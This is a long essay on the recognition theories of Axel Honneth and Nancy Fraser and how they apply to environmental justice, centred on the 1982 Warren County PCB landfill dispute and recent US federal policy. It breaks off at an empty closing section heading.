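# Recognition in environmental justice and technology governance: Honneth, Fraser and their limits

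## Justice as fair shares and justice as equal standing

Theories of recognition, a family of theories in social and political philosophy, hold that people can suffer injustice through how others regard and rank them, as well as through getting less than a fair share of money, safety or other goods. To recognise someone, in this sense, is to treat that person as having a certain worth or standing. Misrecognition is the wrongful denial of that treatment. The two leading theorists are the German philosopher Axel Honneth and the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. Scholars of environmental justice, notably the political theorist David Schlosberg, have drawn on both to describe disputes over who lives beside pollution and who makes that decision. A 1982 dispute over a landfill in North Carolina illustrates most of the distinctions these theories rely on.

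### Warren County

In the summer of 1978 a trucking company sprayed about 31,000 gallons of waste transformer oil along some 240 miles of North Carolina roads. The oil contained PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), toxic industrial chemicals whose manufacture Congress had banned in 1976. The state then had to dispose of about 40,000 cubic yards of contaminated soil. Burying it at one site in the state would cost $2.5 million, while trucking it elsewhere would cost $6.85 million. Officials narrowed some 90 candidate sites to a publicly owned landfill in Chatham County and a tract of farmland near Afton, in Warren County, and chose Afton. The first trucks arrived on 15 September 1982, and over the next six weeks the highway patrol arrested 523 people who had marched or lain down in front of them, according to the Exchange Project's *Real People* (2006), a case history from the University of North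 Carolina.

Part of the residents' complaint concerned the burden itself. Federal guidelines called for at least 50 feet between the bottom of such a landfill and the groundwater. At Afton the groundwater lay at 7 feet, and the state asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive that requirement and two others, which called for an artificial liner and a system beneath it to collect leakage. After a lawsuit, a new design restored the liner and a collection system. The neighbours were poor, in a county that ranked 97th of the state's 100 in income per head. They were also mostly Black. *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills*, a 1983 General Accounting Office study for Congress, reports 1980 census figures of 60% for the county and 66% for the township around the landfill, against 22% for the state. The residents' claim here is *distributive*, that some people carry more than their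 fair share of the burden of waste disposal, and this would be so even if every official had behaved impeccably.

Residents also objected to how the state had made the decision. Because Chatham County owned its landfill, a change of use there was open to public comment. People objected strongly at a hearing on 11 December 1978, and the county commissioners withdrew their offer. The Afton land belonged to a private couple who were willing to sell, and Warren County's residents and commissioners learned of the plan from a local newspaper nine days after the Chatham hearing. The General Accounting Office noted that federal law on PCBs gave the public no right to take part in approving a site. The state chose to hold a hearing in January 1979, after it had already selected the site. Afton had no town government of its own, and Warren County had no elected Black officials before 1980. The residents'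 objection was a *procedural* claim about who had a say and when, and they could have pressed it even if the landfill had turned out to be harmless.

The remaining complaint is a *recognition* claim, because residents objected to being treated as if their health and judgement counted for less than other people's. State and EPA officials repeatedly called the design the "Cadillac of landfills". One Black resident took the phrase as an attempt to soothe Black people with the name of a car they were supposed to covet, and called it "a racist comment within itself". When a group of residents went to Washington with their concerns about the groundwater, an EPA scientific adviser told them that the landfill would not leak, so its distance from the groundwater was irrelevant.

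It is also the claim with the weakest documentary support. A federal judge, W. Earl Britt, found "not one shred of evidence" that race had motivated any official, and in August 1982 he refused the local chapter of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People an injunction, observing that nobody had raised race in the earlier cases. The state also had an innocent explanation. It rated the two finalist sites as essentially equivalent, but Chatham County would not sell, and the attorney general believed the state had no power to force a sale. This explanation answers a charge of racist motive reasonably well, but it answers a charge about standing less well, because one county's residents had an occasion to refuse and the other's did not, which can happen even if no official was hostile to anyone. A sceptic might say that this has become a procedural complaint again. The theorists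 themselves dispute whether the kinds of claim are separable.

Later events give some evidence for separating fair shares from equal standing. By 1993 about 13 feet of water had collected inside the landfill, and residents held the governor to an old promise to clean it up. The state finished the cleanup at the end of 2003, at a cost of $18 million and, at the residents' insistence, to a standard ten times stricter than the federal one. This dealt with the physical burden, but in 2006 the Exchange Project found residents still campaigning to lift the stigma from their community. The stigma was partly economic (one resident recalled a federal lender refusing loans within a certain radius of the site), so the case only suggests that the two kinds of justice are separate.

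### What a distributive theory leaves out

On the distributive view, justice means allocating benefits and burdens properly among the members of a society. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about the right pattern, which might follow equality, need, desert or priority for the worst off, but they agree that the question is who should get which goods, and by what rule. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the most influential example. The view suits toxic waste fairly well, since a landfill is clearly a burden and one can measure how dangerous it is, who lives near it and how close they are.

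Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, criticized this way of thinking in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She accepted that distribution matters, but her first objection was that distributive theorists focus on the final pattern of holdings and take for granted the institutions that produce it, including who has the power to decide. She gave the example of a rural town in Massachusetts whose residents fought a hazardous waste plant because state law gave them no option of rejecting it. Their grievance was about decision-making power, which a description of shares cannot capture.

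Young's other, more fundamental objection was that theorists had stretched the language of distribution to cover rights, opportunities, power and self-respect, which treats relations as things. A right is a rule about what people may do in relation to one another. Similarly, one person respects another by listening, giving reasons and accepting a refusal, so an agency cannot divide respect up and deliver it to a township that lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* describes the general idea as a shift from asking how much a person should have to asking what standing she deserves in relation to others.

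Rawls can reply that the good on his list was the *social bases* of self-respect, the conditions that let people regard themselves as worth something. A state can allot many of these, including votes, legal rights, a decent income and a hearing before work on a site begins. Young accepted that he was not proposing to distribute self-respect itself. A distributive theory can therefore cover much of what respect requires, even if respect is not itself a good. How officials treat people is harder to describe in distributive terms. Two counties might get the same number of hearings, but the officials might listen in one and have already made up their minds in the other.

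### Recognition from Fichte to Taylor

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* distinguishes three meanings of "recognise": grasping a fact (recognising that one has made a mistake), identifying something (recognising a friend in the street) and acknowledging or respecting another being. Theories of recognition concern the last. A planner can use the census to identify who lives in a township without having any regard for them. Recognition adds to identification a positive evaluation and, usually, an obligation to act on it.

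The philosophical idea of recognition comes from German thought around 1800. Johann Gottlieb Fichte argued in his *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796–97) that people cannot become aware of themselves as free agents on their own. Another person must address them with a "summons", which they understand as coming from a free will and calling for a free response. Each can then claim a sphere of freedom only by granting the same to the other.

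G. W. F. Hegel adopted this idea and added conflict. In lectures of 1805–06 he imagined someone attacking another's property, and held that the attacker mainly wants to remind the first possessor, who took the goods as if nobody else were there, that somebody was. This is an early example of a quarrel that seems to be about shares but is about standing. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) the struggle continues until one side dies or submits and becomes the other's slave. The recognition the master then gets does not satisfy him, because it comes from someone whose judgement he considers worthless. Hegel concluded that recognition has to be mutual to be worth having, and that securing it requires institutions, above all an order of rights. Many later theorists have kept the requirement of mutuality, which makes it hard to extend recognition to beings that cannot return it.

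The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor brought the idea of recognition into contemporary politics with his essay "The Politics of Recognition" (1992). Taylor argued that people form their identities in dialogue with others, so a demeaning picture of a person or group can do damage, "imprisoning someone in a false, distorted, and reduced mode of being". He called due recognition "a vital human need". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the essay as more a set of reflections than a worked-out theory, which seems right. Honneth and Fraser developed worked-out theories, and they disagree about whether misrecognition is wrong because it damages identity.

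Taylor's historical account has lasted better than his psychology. Older societies gave *honour* to people according to rank, and honour for some depended on others not having it. As the ranks collapsed, honour split into *respect*, which everyone owes equally to every person as an autonomous agent, and *esteem*, which people give for what is distinctive about someone, such as an achievement, a way of life or a culture. Respect makes sense as an equal entitlement, but esteem involves a judgement of merit, and a favourable judgement given on demand is worth little. Taylor thought that a culture could claim a presumption of worth but had no right to a favourable verdict.

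A politics of equal dignity, which gives everyone the same rights regardless of their differences, can conflict with a politics of difference, which asks institutions to take account of what sets a group apart. Taylor's main example was Quebec, where laws to protect the French language limited who could send children to English-speaking schools. Defenders saw the laws as a way to preserve a distinct society, while critics saw them as unequal treatment of individuals.

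### The environmental justice movement

Environmental justice names both an ideal and a movement. The movement opposes the concentration of pollution and other environmental harm among poor people and people of colour, and demands that they have a say in the decisions. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *PCB Protests historical marker* (2023) credits the Warren County protests with having "sparked" the movement in the United States, although Houston residents had sued over a garbage dump three years earlier.

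The protests first led to studies that counted hazardous waste sites and compared the populations around them. Walter Fauntroy, who was arrested at the landfill, was one of two members of Congress who requested the General Accounting Office study. The office found four commercial or otherwise off-site hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states, three of them in areas with a Black majority. Four sites are very few, and the office did not examine why they had been chosen. The United Church of Christ, a Protestant church that had joined the protests, produced a national study through its Commission for Racial Justice. *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) compared communities that had commercial hazardous waste facilities with those that had none. Minorities made up on average 12% of the population in communities with no facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those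 with two or more facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. Among the variables tested, race was the strongest predictor of where facilities were located, ahead of income, and it remained so after the researchers controlled for urbanisation and region.

Some of the commission's other figures are weaker evidence. Three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with uncontrolled toxic waste sites, but so did more than half of the whole population. Data on who lives near facilities at a single point in time also cannot show whether the facilities or the residents came first. Later evidence was mixed. *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995), from the same congressional office, GAO, reported that fewer than half of ordinary municipal landfills had a higher share of minority or low-income people living within a mile than the rest of the county had. It also reported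 that ten earlier studies of waste facilities disagreed with one another. The distributive claim is empirical, and it can hold for some kinds of waste but not others.

The movement's own statement of its aims went well beyond distribution. In October 1991 around 1,100 people attended the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington, which adopted the 17 articles of the United Church of Christ's *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). The articles include all three kinds of claim. Principle 9 concerns compensation and reparations for victims. Principle 7 demands "the right to participate as equal partners at every level of decision-making", from needs assessment to enforcement. Principle 2 would base public policy on "mutual respect and justice for all peoples". The delegates wanted esteem as well as respect, since the preamble speaks of celebrating each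 people's cultures and languages. Two other articles do not fit neatly into these categories. Principle 11 concerns the treaties and sovereignty of Native peoples, and Principle 1 affirms "the sacredness of Mother Earth" and the interdependence of all species.

### US federal policy since 2025

The commission had asked in 1987 for a presidential order and a dedicated office at the EPA, and the movement got versions of both. In 1994 President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12898 told federal agencies to make environmental justice part of their mission, and President Joe Biden widened the policy with further orders in 2021 and 2023. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's orders and told agencies to close their environmental justice offices (Congressional Research Service, *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*, 2025). He revoked Clinton's order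 the next day through Executive Order 14173 (Federal Register, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity*, 2025). These orders did not change the statutes. The EPA must still consider at-risk groups when it reviews national air quality standards, for example. But agencies no longer have a general mandate to consider environmental justice in their rules and enforcement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025).

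In March 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it would terminate its environmental justice arm. *With Latest Round of Terminations, Trump Administration Continues Dismantling EPA's Environmental Justice Portfolio* reports the agency's confirmation to Inside Climate News that by late August it had abolished the office and a further 29 posts at headquarters. Lee Zeldin, the agency's administrator, justified the decision in March partly on distributive grounds, saying that the money had gone to activists instead of to cleaning up the communities in question. He also used the vocabulary of recognition, promising to serve every American "with equal dignity and respect" and describing the old programmes as "forced discrimination". This is a strict form of Taylor's politics of equal dignity, which treats paying attention to a group's particular situation as wrong in itself. The delegates of 1991 had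 also asked for policy free of "any form of discrimination or bias", but they thought that this required paying attention to such situations.

The legal test for discrimination has moved in the same direction. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and regulations under it had long covered *disparate impact*, meaning practices that fall harder on one racial group, whatever anyone intended. On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its own Title VI regulations, arguing that the statute's original meaning does not support it. *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the EPA sent the White House a rule in August 2026 that would rescind parts of its nondiscrimination regulations. Without disparate impact, a community that challenges a landfill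 as racially discriminatory has to prove intent, and Judge Britt could find no evidence of intent in Warren County.

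## Honneth: recognition as a condition of an undamaged relation to oneself

Axel Honneth belongs to the Frankfurt School, a German tradition of social thought whose theorists look for standards for criticising a society in what its own members expect and resent. His best-known book, *The Struggle for Recognition*, came out in German in 1992 and in English in 1995. In it, Honneth takes from the young Hegel the idea that people become independent persons only through recognition by others. He takes his account of how this happens from the American social psychologist George Herbert Mead, who held that a child learns to see herself through the eyes of the people she deals with. Honneth adds that a person needs three kinds of recognition, that each makes possible a different relation to herself, and that withholding any of them injures her.

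A person's "relation to self" is roughly the set of attitudes she acts from, such as whether she trusts her own needs, thinks she has a right to a say, and believes she has something to offer. In *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*, Ikäheimo (2022) points out that Honneth often writes of "identity" but mainly means these attitudes. Taylor, by contrast, was interested in the qualities that distinguish one person or culture from another. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, the central chapter of his book, Honneth (1995) arranges the theory roughly as follows.

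| Form of recognition | What it affirms in a person | Relation to self | Matching injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Needs and emotions | Self-confidence | Abuse, rape |
| Legal respect | Moral responsibility | Self-respect | Denial of rights, exclusion |
| Social esteem | Particular traits and abilities | Self-esteem | Denigration, insult |

### Love and self-confidence

Honneth uses "love" to mean any strong emotional attachment among a small number of people, including friendship and parenthood as well as romance. His model is the bond between an infant and its mother, as the English paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott described it. In the first months, the infant does not distinguish itself from the person who holds and feeds it. Then the mother returns to her routine and stops meeting every want immediately. The infant discovers that she is beyond its control, and it hits,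 bites and kicks her. If she survives this without taking revenge or withdrawing her love, the child learns that she is a separate person and that her care is dependable. Winnicott thought this gives the child a capacity to be alone without anxiety. Honneth calls the result basic self-confidence and considers it a precondition for self-respect and self-esteem.

The matching injury is violence against the body, such as rape, torture and abuse. Besides causing pain, such violence puts the victim at someone else's mercy, and she can lose the trust in her own body and in other people that early care built up.

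Energy policy offers only a loose example. *Revisiting recognition in energy justice* (Van Uffelen, 2022) suggests that high energy prices can count as misrecognition of this kind when they prevent a household from creating a comfortable, stress-free home. A cold house puts a family under strain, but nobody has violated anybody, and many households that cannot afford heating are loving ones. The example better illustrates what politics can do about love. Nobody can claim a right to a particular person's affection, and Honneth says that affection is not a matter of choice, but governments can affect the conditions under which people care for one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions long or inflexible working hours and poor childcare, and fuel bills would fit on the same list.

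### Legal respect and self-respect

Legal recognition, unlike love, is due to everyone and does not depend on liking them. Honneth regards this as a modern achievement. In societies organised by rank, people's rights came with their social role, and the law protected their dignity only as holders of that role. Modern law is supposed to be legitimate because everyone subject to it could agree to it as a free and equal person. This presupposes that everyone can judge moral norms reasonably, so citizens who obey the law credit one another with this capacity.

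The list of things a person needs to exercise the capacity has grown. Honneth relies on the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who assigned civil rights such as liberty and property to the eighteenth century, political rights to the nineteenth and social rights to the twentieth. At each step, disadvantaged groups argued that the rights already granted meant little without further ones. A vote is of limited use to someone with no schooling or economic security, so demands for equal citizenship came to include education and welfare.

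Honneth's claim that having rights changes how people think of themselves is less obvious. He supports it mainly with a thought experiment by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In Feinberg's "Nowheresville", people are kind, feel obligations to one another and even have a system of law, but nobody has any rights. They may be as well off as people elsewhere, yet none of them can claim anything as their due. Feinberg concluded that they would lack a minimal self-respect, because having rights enables people "to look others in the eye".

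The matching injury is the denial of rights that other members of the society have. Van Uffelen gives the example of a law that leaves lithium miners unprotected from unsafe working conditions, which may make them feel less worthy of protection than the owner of the company. She also describes a decision process that excludes citizens and so disregards their capacity to judge for themselves. Warren County fits this description, since federal law on PCBs gave its residents no right to take part in approving the landfill.

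### Social esteem and self-esteem

Honneth argues that people can feel valuable only for something they do not share with everyone else. Esteem therefore depends on particular abilities and achievements, which a society judges by its shared goals. These goals are vague enough that groups compete to interpret them in ways that make their own work and way of life look valuable. Honneth (2018), in *A dinâmica social do desrespeito*, the Portuguese translation of his 1993 Berlin lecture, uses housework as an example. In a culture with masculine values, raising children and keeping house earned little esteem, so the women who did this work had less chance of gaining the esteem on which a positive view of oneself depends.

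The matching injury is the denigration of a person's way of life or abilities. Van Uffelen's example from energy is that phasing out coal may affect miners' self-esteem. When a government decides to stop burning coal, it changes the goals by which people measure contributions, and work once seen as a service to the country may come to be seen as a source of harm. The miners lose esteem, but it does not follow that anyone has wronged them. Ikäheimo argues convincingly that Honneth never claimed that everyone has a right to be esteemed. Honneth wanted contributions to be judged fairly, so that everyone with something worthwhile to contribute has a chance of esteem. In his words, nobody should be "collectively denigrated". On this reading, closing a mine is not in itself misrecognition. It would become misrecognition if officials spoke of miners as backward or as culprits, or if the closure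 left them with no way of contributing that their society values, and redundancy pay alone would not remedy either wrong.

Ikäheimo also raises a puzzle about esteem. Valuing someone for a contribution looks like valuing her for being useful, which is an odd thing to demand on moral grounds. He considers two solutions. One is that workers may be demanding a say in the standards by which others judge their work. The moral part of the demand would then concern respect, and esteem would not be an independent form of recognition. The other is that people do some of their work for the sake of others, and the fitting response to that is gratitude. Gratitude seems to suit the miners better. If they think of their work as having kept other people warm, they may resent ingratitude even when the new jobs pay as well as the old ones.

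The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection, from Young among others, that no culturally neutral criteria of merit exist. It also notes that some of the features people value most in themselves are not contributions to the common good. People in a mining town, for example, might care more about their choirs or their dialect than about the town's output.

### The argument and its premises

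Honneth's case that all this is a matter of justice has four premises:

1. People can develop and keep a healthy relation to themselves only through recognition by others.
2. Anyone who denies them due recognition therefore injures them.
3. Such injuries motivate people to take part in social struggles.
4. A just social order secures the conditions of recognition for everyone.

The evidence that people depend on others is strongest for infancy. Honneth cites the psychoanalyst René Spitz, who observed severe disturbances in infants who had lost maternal care even though their physical needs were met. The evidence is much thinner for rights. Honneth describes the link between legal recognition and self-respect as a conceptual claim "for which empirical support is, as yet, completely lacking", partly because self-respect becomes visible mainly when people suffer from its absence. His best evidence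 comes from the American civil rights movement, whose publications regularly described legal inferiority as a source of crippling shame.

Ikäheimo doubts that rights guarantee self-respect even in principle. States give basic rights to people with severe mental disabilities who may never be able to make moral judgements, so having rights does not imply that others respect one's judgement. And someone who can make moral judgements may never think of her rights as a sign of respect for that ability.

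Rogers (2009), in *Rereading Honneth*, challenges the link between legal recognition and self-worth by arguing that people without such recognition have often built a sense of their own worth. Enslaved Black Americans read the biblical story of Exodus as a story about themselves, and the communities they formed around it affirmed a dignity that their masters and the law denied. Honneth borrowed the term "social death" from the sociologist Orlando Patterson to describe the condition of people without rights. Rogers thinks this description attributes far too much power to oppressors over the minds of the people they oppress.

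This seems right, so the first premise is plausible only in a weaker form. People need recognition from somebody, but it does not have to come from the state or the majority. Honneth's readers disagree about what he requires, so it is unclear how far he could accept this. In *Recognition, Redistribution, and Democracy* (2005), Zurn says that people usually gain esteem in groups smaller than the whole citizenry. Rogers understands Honneth to mean that only the standards of the entire community count. On that reading, "black is beautiful" could not have supported anyone's self-esteem until the white majority agreed.

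The claim that misrecognition injures people has some support in ordinary language. Honneth (1992) observes that people who feel morally wronged describe what happened in terms such as "insult" and "humiliation", which refer to a refusal of recognition. But the history Rogers describes also casts doubt on this premise. If some enslaved people kept their self-respect, slavery still wronged them just as much as it wronged the others, so psychological damage cannot be the whole of the wrong. A defender of Honneth could reasonably reply that the wrong lies in attacking something people depend on, whether or not the attack succeeds. But this reply moves the wrong from the victim's psychology to how others treat her, which is close to Fraser's view.

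Honneth argues against theories that explain conflict by competing interests. Alexander and Lara, in *Honneth's New Critical Theory of Recognition*, quote his complaint that a "fixation on the dimension of interests" has hidden the importance of moral feelings. In his Berlin lecture, he draws on historical and sociological research on lower-class protest to argue that protesters regularly act because someone has violated their intuitive sense of justice, and seldom because they hold explicit moral principles. In his account, this sense centres on expectations about dignity, honour and integrity, and people react with shame, anger and indignation when others disappoint those expectations. Zurn adds that people may organise politically once they understand disrespect as the normal experience of everyone in their group. Honneth makes an exception for love, whose injuries he thinks are too private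 to start a public conflict. This is hard to reconcile with feminist campaigns against domestic violence.

Rogers finds a paradox here. If misrecognition prevents people from developing a sound sense of themselves, its victims would be more likely to accept degradation as normal than to resist it. Two of Honneth's remarks help a little. In the lecture he speaks of a *threatened* loss of personality, which suggests that the person can still fight back, and in the book he says that active protest can itself free people from shame. But if the damage is only partial, something else has to explain why some injured groups revolt and others do not. Rogers argues that the groups that resist have usually built some recognition of their own first.

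The last premise needs a standard of justice, and Honneth's is whether a society lets individuals realise themselves, meaning that they can work out and pursue lives of their own. He calls this a "formal" conception of the good life because it specifies the conditions people need but not what they should pursue. Ikäheimo reports that many commentators object that individual self-realisation is itself a particular ideal, one that belongs to modern Europe and that other cultures do not necessarily share. Honneth has wavered on this point since the book appeared. It matters particularly in environmental disputes, since some of the people involved think of a good life mainly in terms of their obligations to a community or a place.

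### Feelings of disrespect as evidence of injustice

Honneth wants critics of society to start from complaints people already have. His predecessor in the Frankfurt School, Jürgen Habermas, had based the standard for criticism on the rules that make free and equal communication possible. Honneth objects in his lecture that people experience injustice as an injury to who they are, never as a restriction on rules of speech, so feelings of disrespect give a critic better evidence of what is wrong. In "Recognition and Justice" (2004), he holds that people judge social injustice by whether they are denied recognition they consider legitimate. Researchers applying this to energy disputes would study what protesters say they have suffered before deciding which kind of injustice is at issue.

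People can feel disrespected without being wronged, which is a problem for Honneth's account. Van Uffelen gives the example of neo-Nazis, who would have a valid claim if feeling disrespected were enough. According to her, Honneth saw the problem and suggested in *The Struggle for Recognition* that mass action is a better sign of injustice than individual grievance. She thinks this does not fully solve the problem, and she is right, because many people can share a vile grievance.

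Honneth has a better reply. As the handbook chapter *Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition* summarises his view, a struggle deserves support to the extent that it would provide the preconditions for self-realisation through love, respect and esteem. Neo-Nazis fail this test because the standing they demand depends on degrading other people. Some of them may have suffered real contempt or exclusion, which would call for a remedy, but they have no claim to the one they ask for.

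This reply works, but it makes the validity of a complaint depend on the test, and the feeling only gives someone a reason to apply it. The test also cannot simply be whether a movement improves its members' relation to themselves, because a young man may well gain self-confidence and self-esteem from his neo-Nazi comrades. *Disrespect and rebellion* (2013) makes a related criticism, that Honneth's emphasis on the individual's relation to self leads him to misinterpret the features of revolts that bring progress. The neo-Nazi case suggests that the test should be whether everyone could have the recognition in question at the same time.

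The opposite difficulty is that people can suffer injustice without feeling it. Van Uffelen describes a household in energy poverty whose members rarely visit anyone or receive visitors, so they do not realise that their home is much colder than average, and they have got used to the discomfort. She also repeats Hegel's example of an eighteenth-century lord who regularly beats his maid. Everyone, including the maid, considers him a decent man by the norms of the time, and she does not think she deserves better. People can also identify an injustice without suffering from it, as when well-off households campaign for those who cannot afford heating.

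Honneth concedes that people's moral sense is not always reliable. His theory can describe the maid's situation rather well, since the injury is a damaged relation to oneself, and her belief that she deserves the beatings is that damage. The household is harder for the theory to describe. Its members may think well of themselves and not know how warm other homes are. They would then lack information and heat, but nothing obvious would be wrong with how they regard themselves.

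Who makes the diagnosis is also a problem. If the maid says she is content, someone else has to say she is mistaken about her own life, and overriding people's judgement about their own lives normally fails to respect them. Honneth could answer that the observer should change the conditions, such as the law on assault, and leave the maid to judge for herself afterwards. Van Uffelen proposes beginning with people's experiences and then discussing them with the people affected. This would help in many energy disputes, but less with someone whose upbringing has taught her to expect nothing.

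### What counts as progress

Since feelings cannot settle which demands are justified, Honneth needs a way to tell better arrangements of recognition from worse ones. In his first chapter of *Redistribution or Recognition?* (Fraser and Honneth, 2003), he proposes two criteria. He counts a change as progress if it opens up more aspects of people's personalities to recognition, which he calls individualisation, or if it brings more people into existing relations of recognition, which he calls inclusion. Marshall, quoted in *The Struggle for Recognition*, describes the history of citizenship in similar terms, as "an enrichment of the stuff of which the status is made" together with growth in how many people hold it. Social rights enriched the status, and giving the vote to people without property extended it to more people.

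Both criteria, inclusion and individualisation, apply to decisions about land and energy. Giving everyone who lives near a proposed landfill a right to a hearing is a case of inclusion. If officials begin to value farmers' knowledge of the local groundwater as well as engineers', that is individualisation, because another kind of ability now earns esteem.

Honneth argues that critics can find these standards in the principles modern societies already use to justify themselves, because current practice falls short of those principles. *Introduction* (2020), an account of his critical theory, quotes a phrase about a "surplus of rational norms" that "press for their own realization". Equality before the law is the clearest case. Women who demanded the vote could appeal to the existing principle and ask why it applied only to men. Similarly, a society that claims to reward achievement has no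 good reason to ignore the work of raising children. Honneth uses the same reasoning to argue that disputes over pay are disputes about recognition, a claim Fraser rejects.

The argument is attractive because it lets critics hold a society to principles it already accepts. But people can sincerely interpret the same principle in opposite ways. Lee Zeldin appealed to equal respect when he closed the EPA's environmental justice programmes, and the programmes' supporters had appealed to it too. Honneth's criteria favour the supporters, since officials who are no longer allowed to consider a community's particular situation recognise less about the people who live there. Zeldin would presumably say that the programmes had excluded people. The criteria at least allow someone to investigate the dispute by asking who gained or lost a hearing when the programmes closed. The closures also show that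 societies can withdraw recognition after granting it, so the surplus in a principle gives critics an argument but does not guarantee that they will win.

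## Fraser: misrecognition as a barrier to taking part as a peer

Nancy Fraser agrees with Honneth that people can suffer injustice through how others rank them, but she locates the wrong in their social position rather than in their relation to themselves. In her view, a society misrecognises people when its institutions make them less than full partners in social life, whether or not they feel hurt. Fraser (1996) presented the idea in a lecture at Stanford University, *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, and a later version of the lecture opens her debate with Honneth.

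### Misrecognition as subordinate status

In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser (2000) calls her account the *status model*. It defines misrecognition as *status subordination*, "an institutionalized relation of social subordination". Misrecognition requires institutions that regulate how people interact according to values that mark some of them as inferior or invisible. It is not enough for others to think badly of someone. Her examples are marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples, welfare policies that treat single mothers as irresponsible scroungers, and police practices that associate Black people with crime. The values may be written into a statute or an administrative code, or they may survive only as a custom. The remedy depends on which form they take, since repealing a statute does little against a custom.

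Fraser takes the word "status" from the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished it from economic class. Zurn (2003), in *Identity or Status?*, points out that she changes its meaning. Members of Weber's status groups share a sense of honour and guard it against outsiders, whereas members of Fraser's need no such feeling and may not even notice that they form a group. Zurn gives the example of Italian Americans. Demeaning stereotypes of them persist but perhaps no longer stop anyone from taking part in American life as an equal, in which case they no longer amount to misrecognition on the status model.

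On Fraser's account, the residents of Warren County would have to show that the state's way of choosing a site depended on values that ranked them below other people. They would not have to find a hostile official, as Judge Britt required, or show that anyone's self-respect had suffered. The phrase "Cadillac of landfills" would not be enough by itself. The rules that gave Chatham County's residents an early hearing might be better evidence, but those rules depended on who owned the land, so someone would still have to connect them to a low regard for places like Afton. Fraser also allows for a separate, political kind of obstacle, such as voting rules that leave a permanent minority without a voice, and the siting rules may be one of these.

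### Participatory parity

Fraser's standard of justice is *participatory parity*, which requires social arrangements that let all adult members of society interact as peers. Fraser (2007) sets two conditions for it in *Feminist Politics in the Age of Recognition*.

The *objective* condition is that people have enough material means to be independent and to have a "voice". It rules out deprivation, exploitation, and gross inequalities in wealth, income and leisure time. Fraser accepts that some inequality is harmless and leaves open how much is too much.

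The *intersubjective* condition requires that the cultural values built into institutions express equal respect for all participants and give them an equal opportunity to win social esteem. It does not entitle anyone to esteem itself. A farmer cannot demand that a panel admire her theory about the local groundwater, but the panel may not discount it because of her race or accent.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. Fraser's lecture mentions a Black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to pick him up. He has money and legal rights, but drivers still refuse him an ordinary service. The opposite case is the household in energy poverty that gave Honneth's theory trouble. Fraser can simply say that its members lack the resources to take part in social life on the same footing as their neighbours. (Whether that lack is itself a kind of misrecognition is the main point on which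 she and Honneth disagree.)

Parity, in Fraser's sense, is a quality of interaction that equal numbers cannot guarantee. She contrasts it with the French law of *parité*, which requires women to fill half the places on electoral lists. Some Communist countries came close to equal numbers of men and women in politics, but women there were still far from equal. Her standard also covers economic obstacles, such as the "double shift" of paid work and housework that leaves many women no time for politics. It applies in labour markets, families, sexual relations and voluntary associations as well as in legislatures, although what it requires varies among them.

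A siting committee could therefore reserve half its seats for a landfill's neighbours and still fall short of parity. The objective condition fails if the neighbours lose a day's pay whenever they attend, and the intersubjective condition fails if the engineers treat everything the neighbours report as anecdote. Parity also covers much that even an excellent committee would leave out, such as whether banks will lend to people who live near the site.

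Parity requires that people be able to take part as peers, but they may choose not to. Fraser says that the Amish, a Christian group in the United States that keeps apart from modern society, are entitled to withdraw, but not to deprive their children of the skills they would need to take part as peers if they later chose to leave.

### Three cultural injustices and two mistakes about difference

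In her lecture, Fraser lists three forms of cultural injustice. *Cultural domination* means subjecting people to another culture's ways of interpreting and communicating, which are alien or hostile to their own. A community would suffer it if it could object to a dam only by putting a price on a burial ground. *Nonrecognition* means making people invisible in a culture's authoritative ways of representing the world, as when a planning map marks winter grazing land as vacant. *Disrespect* means routinely disparaging people through stereotypes, in public or in everyday dealings. Officials would do this if they described everyone opposed to a waste plant as hysterical.

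Taken alone, these definitions might include insults without institutional backing, and Zurn notes that Fraser's early formulations were ambiguous about this. *Equality, Identity and Social Justice* says more clearly that the three injustices arise when institutionalised values deprive groups of their standing as full partners. On this reading, a caricature in a newspaper becomes an injustice when officials, employers or doctors treat people according to the same stereotype.

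Institutions can make two opposite mistakes about difference. They can burden people with differences that others have invented or exaggerated, which Fraser calls "othering". Apartheid did this when it denied Black South Africans the vote. They can also ignore a difference that matters, which she calls "saming", a term she borrows from the literary scholar Naomi Schor. Her example is a mostly Christian country that gives everyone the vote but holds an election on a Jewish holiday. Saming may also be common in environmental regulation. For example, an agency that calculates a safe level of mercury in a river from the average person's diet overlooks families who live on the fish they catch.

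For Fraser, then, whether justice requires institutions to recognise difference depends on what prevents people from participating. Black South Africans needed the same vote as everyone else, while Jewish voters needed a different election date. In other cases it may help more to show that a supposedly neutral standard reflects the habits of a dominant group, or to break down the categories that divide people. She criticises Taylor and Honneth for treating recognition of one's distinctiveness as a universal need, since this does not explain why men and heterosexuals so rarely ask for it. Zurn replies that neither of them holds this view, noting that Taylor argues only for a presumption of worth. Fraser's practical advice does not depend on who is right about Taylor.

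The advice is hard to follow when a group faces both mistakes at once. Feminists once split over laws that protected women workers, some of which limited women's employment and kept some women out of better-paid jobs. But when reformers dismantled coverture, the legal doctrine that placed a wife under her husband's authority, some women who still needed support from husbands and fathers lost their traditional grounds for claiming it.

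### Testing a claim between groups and within them

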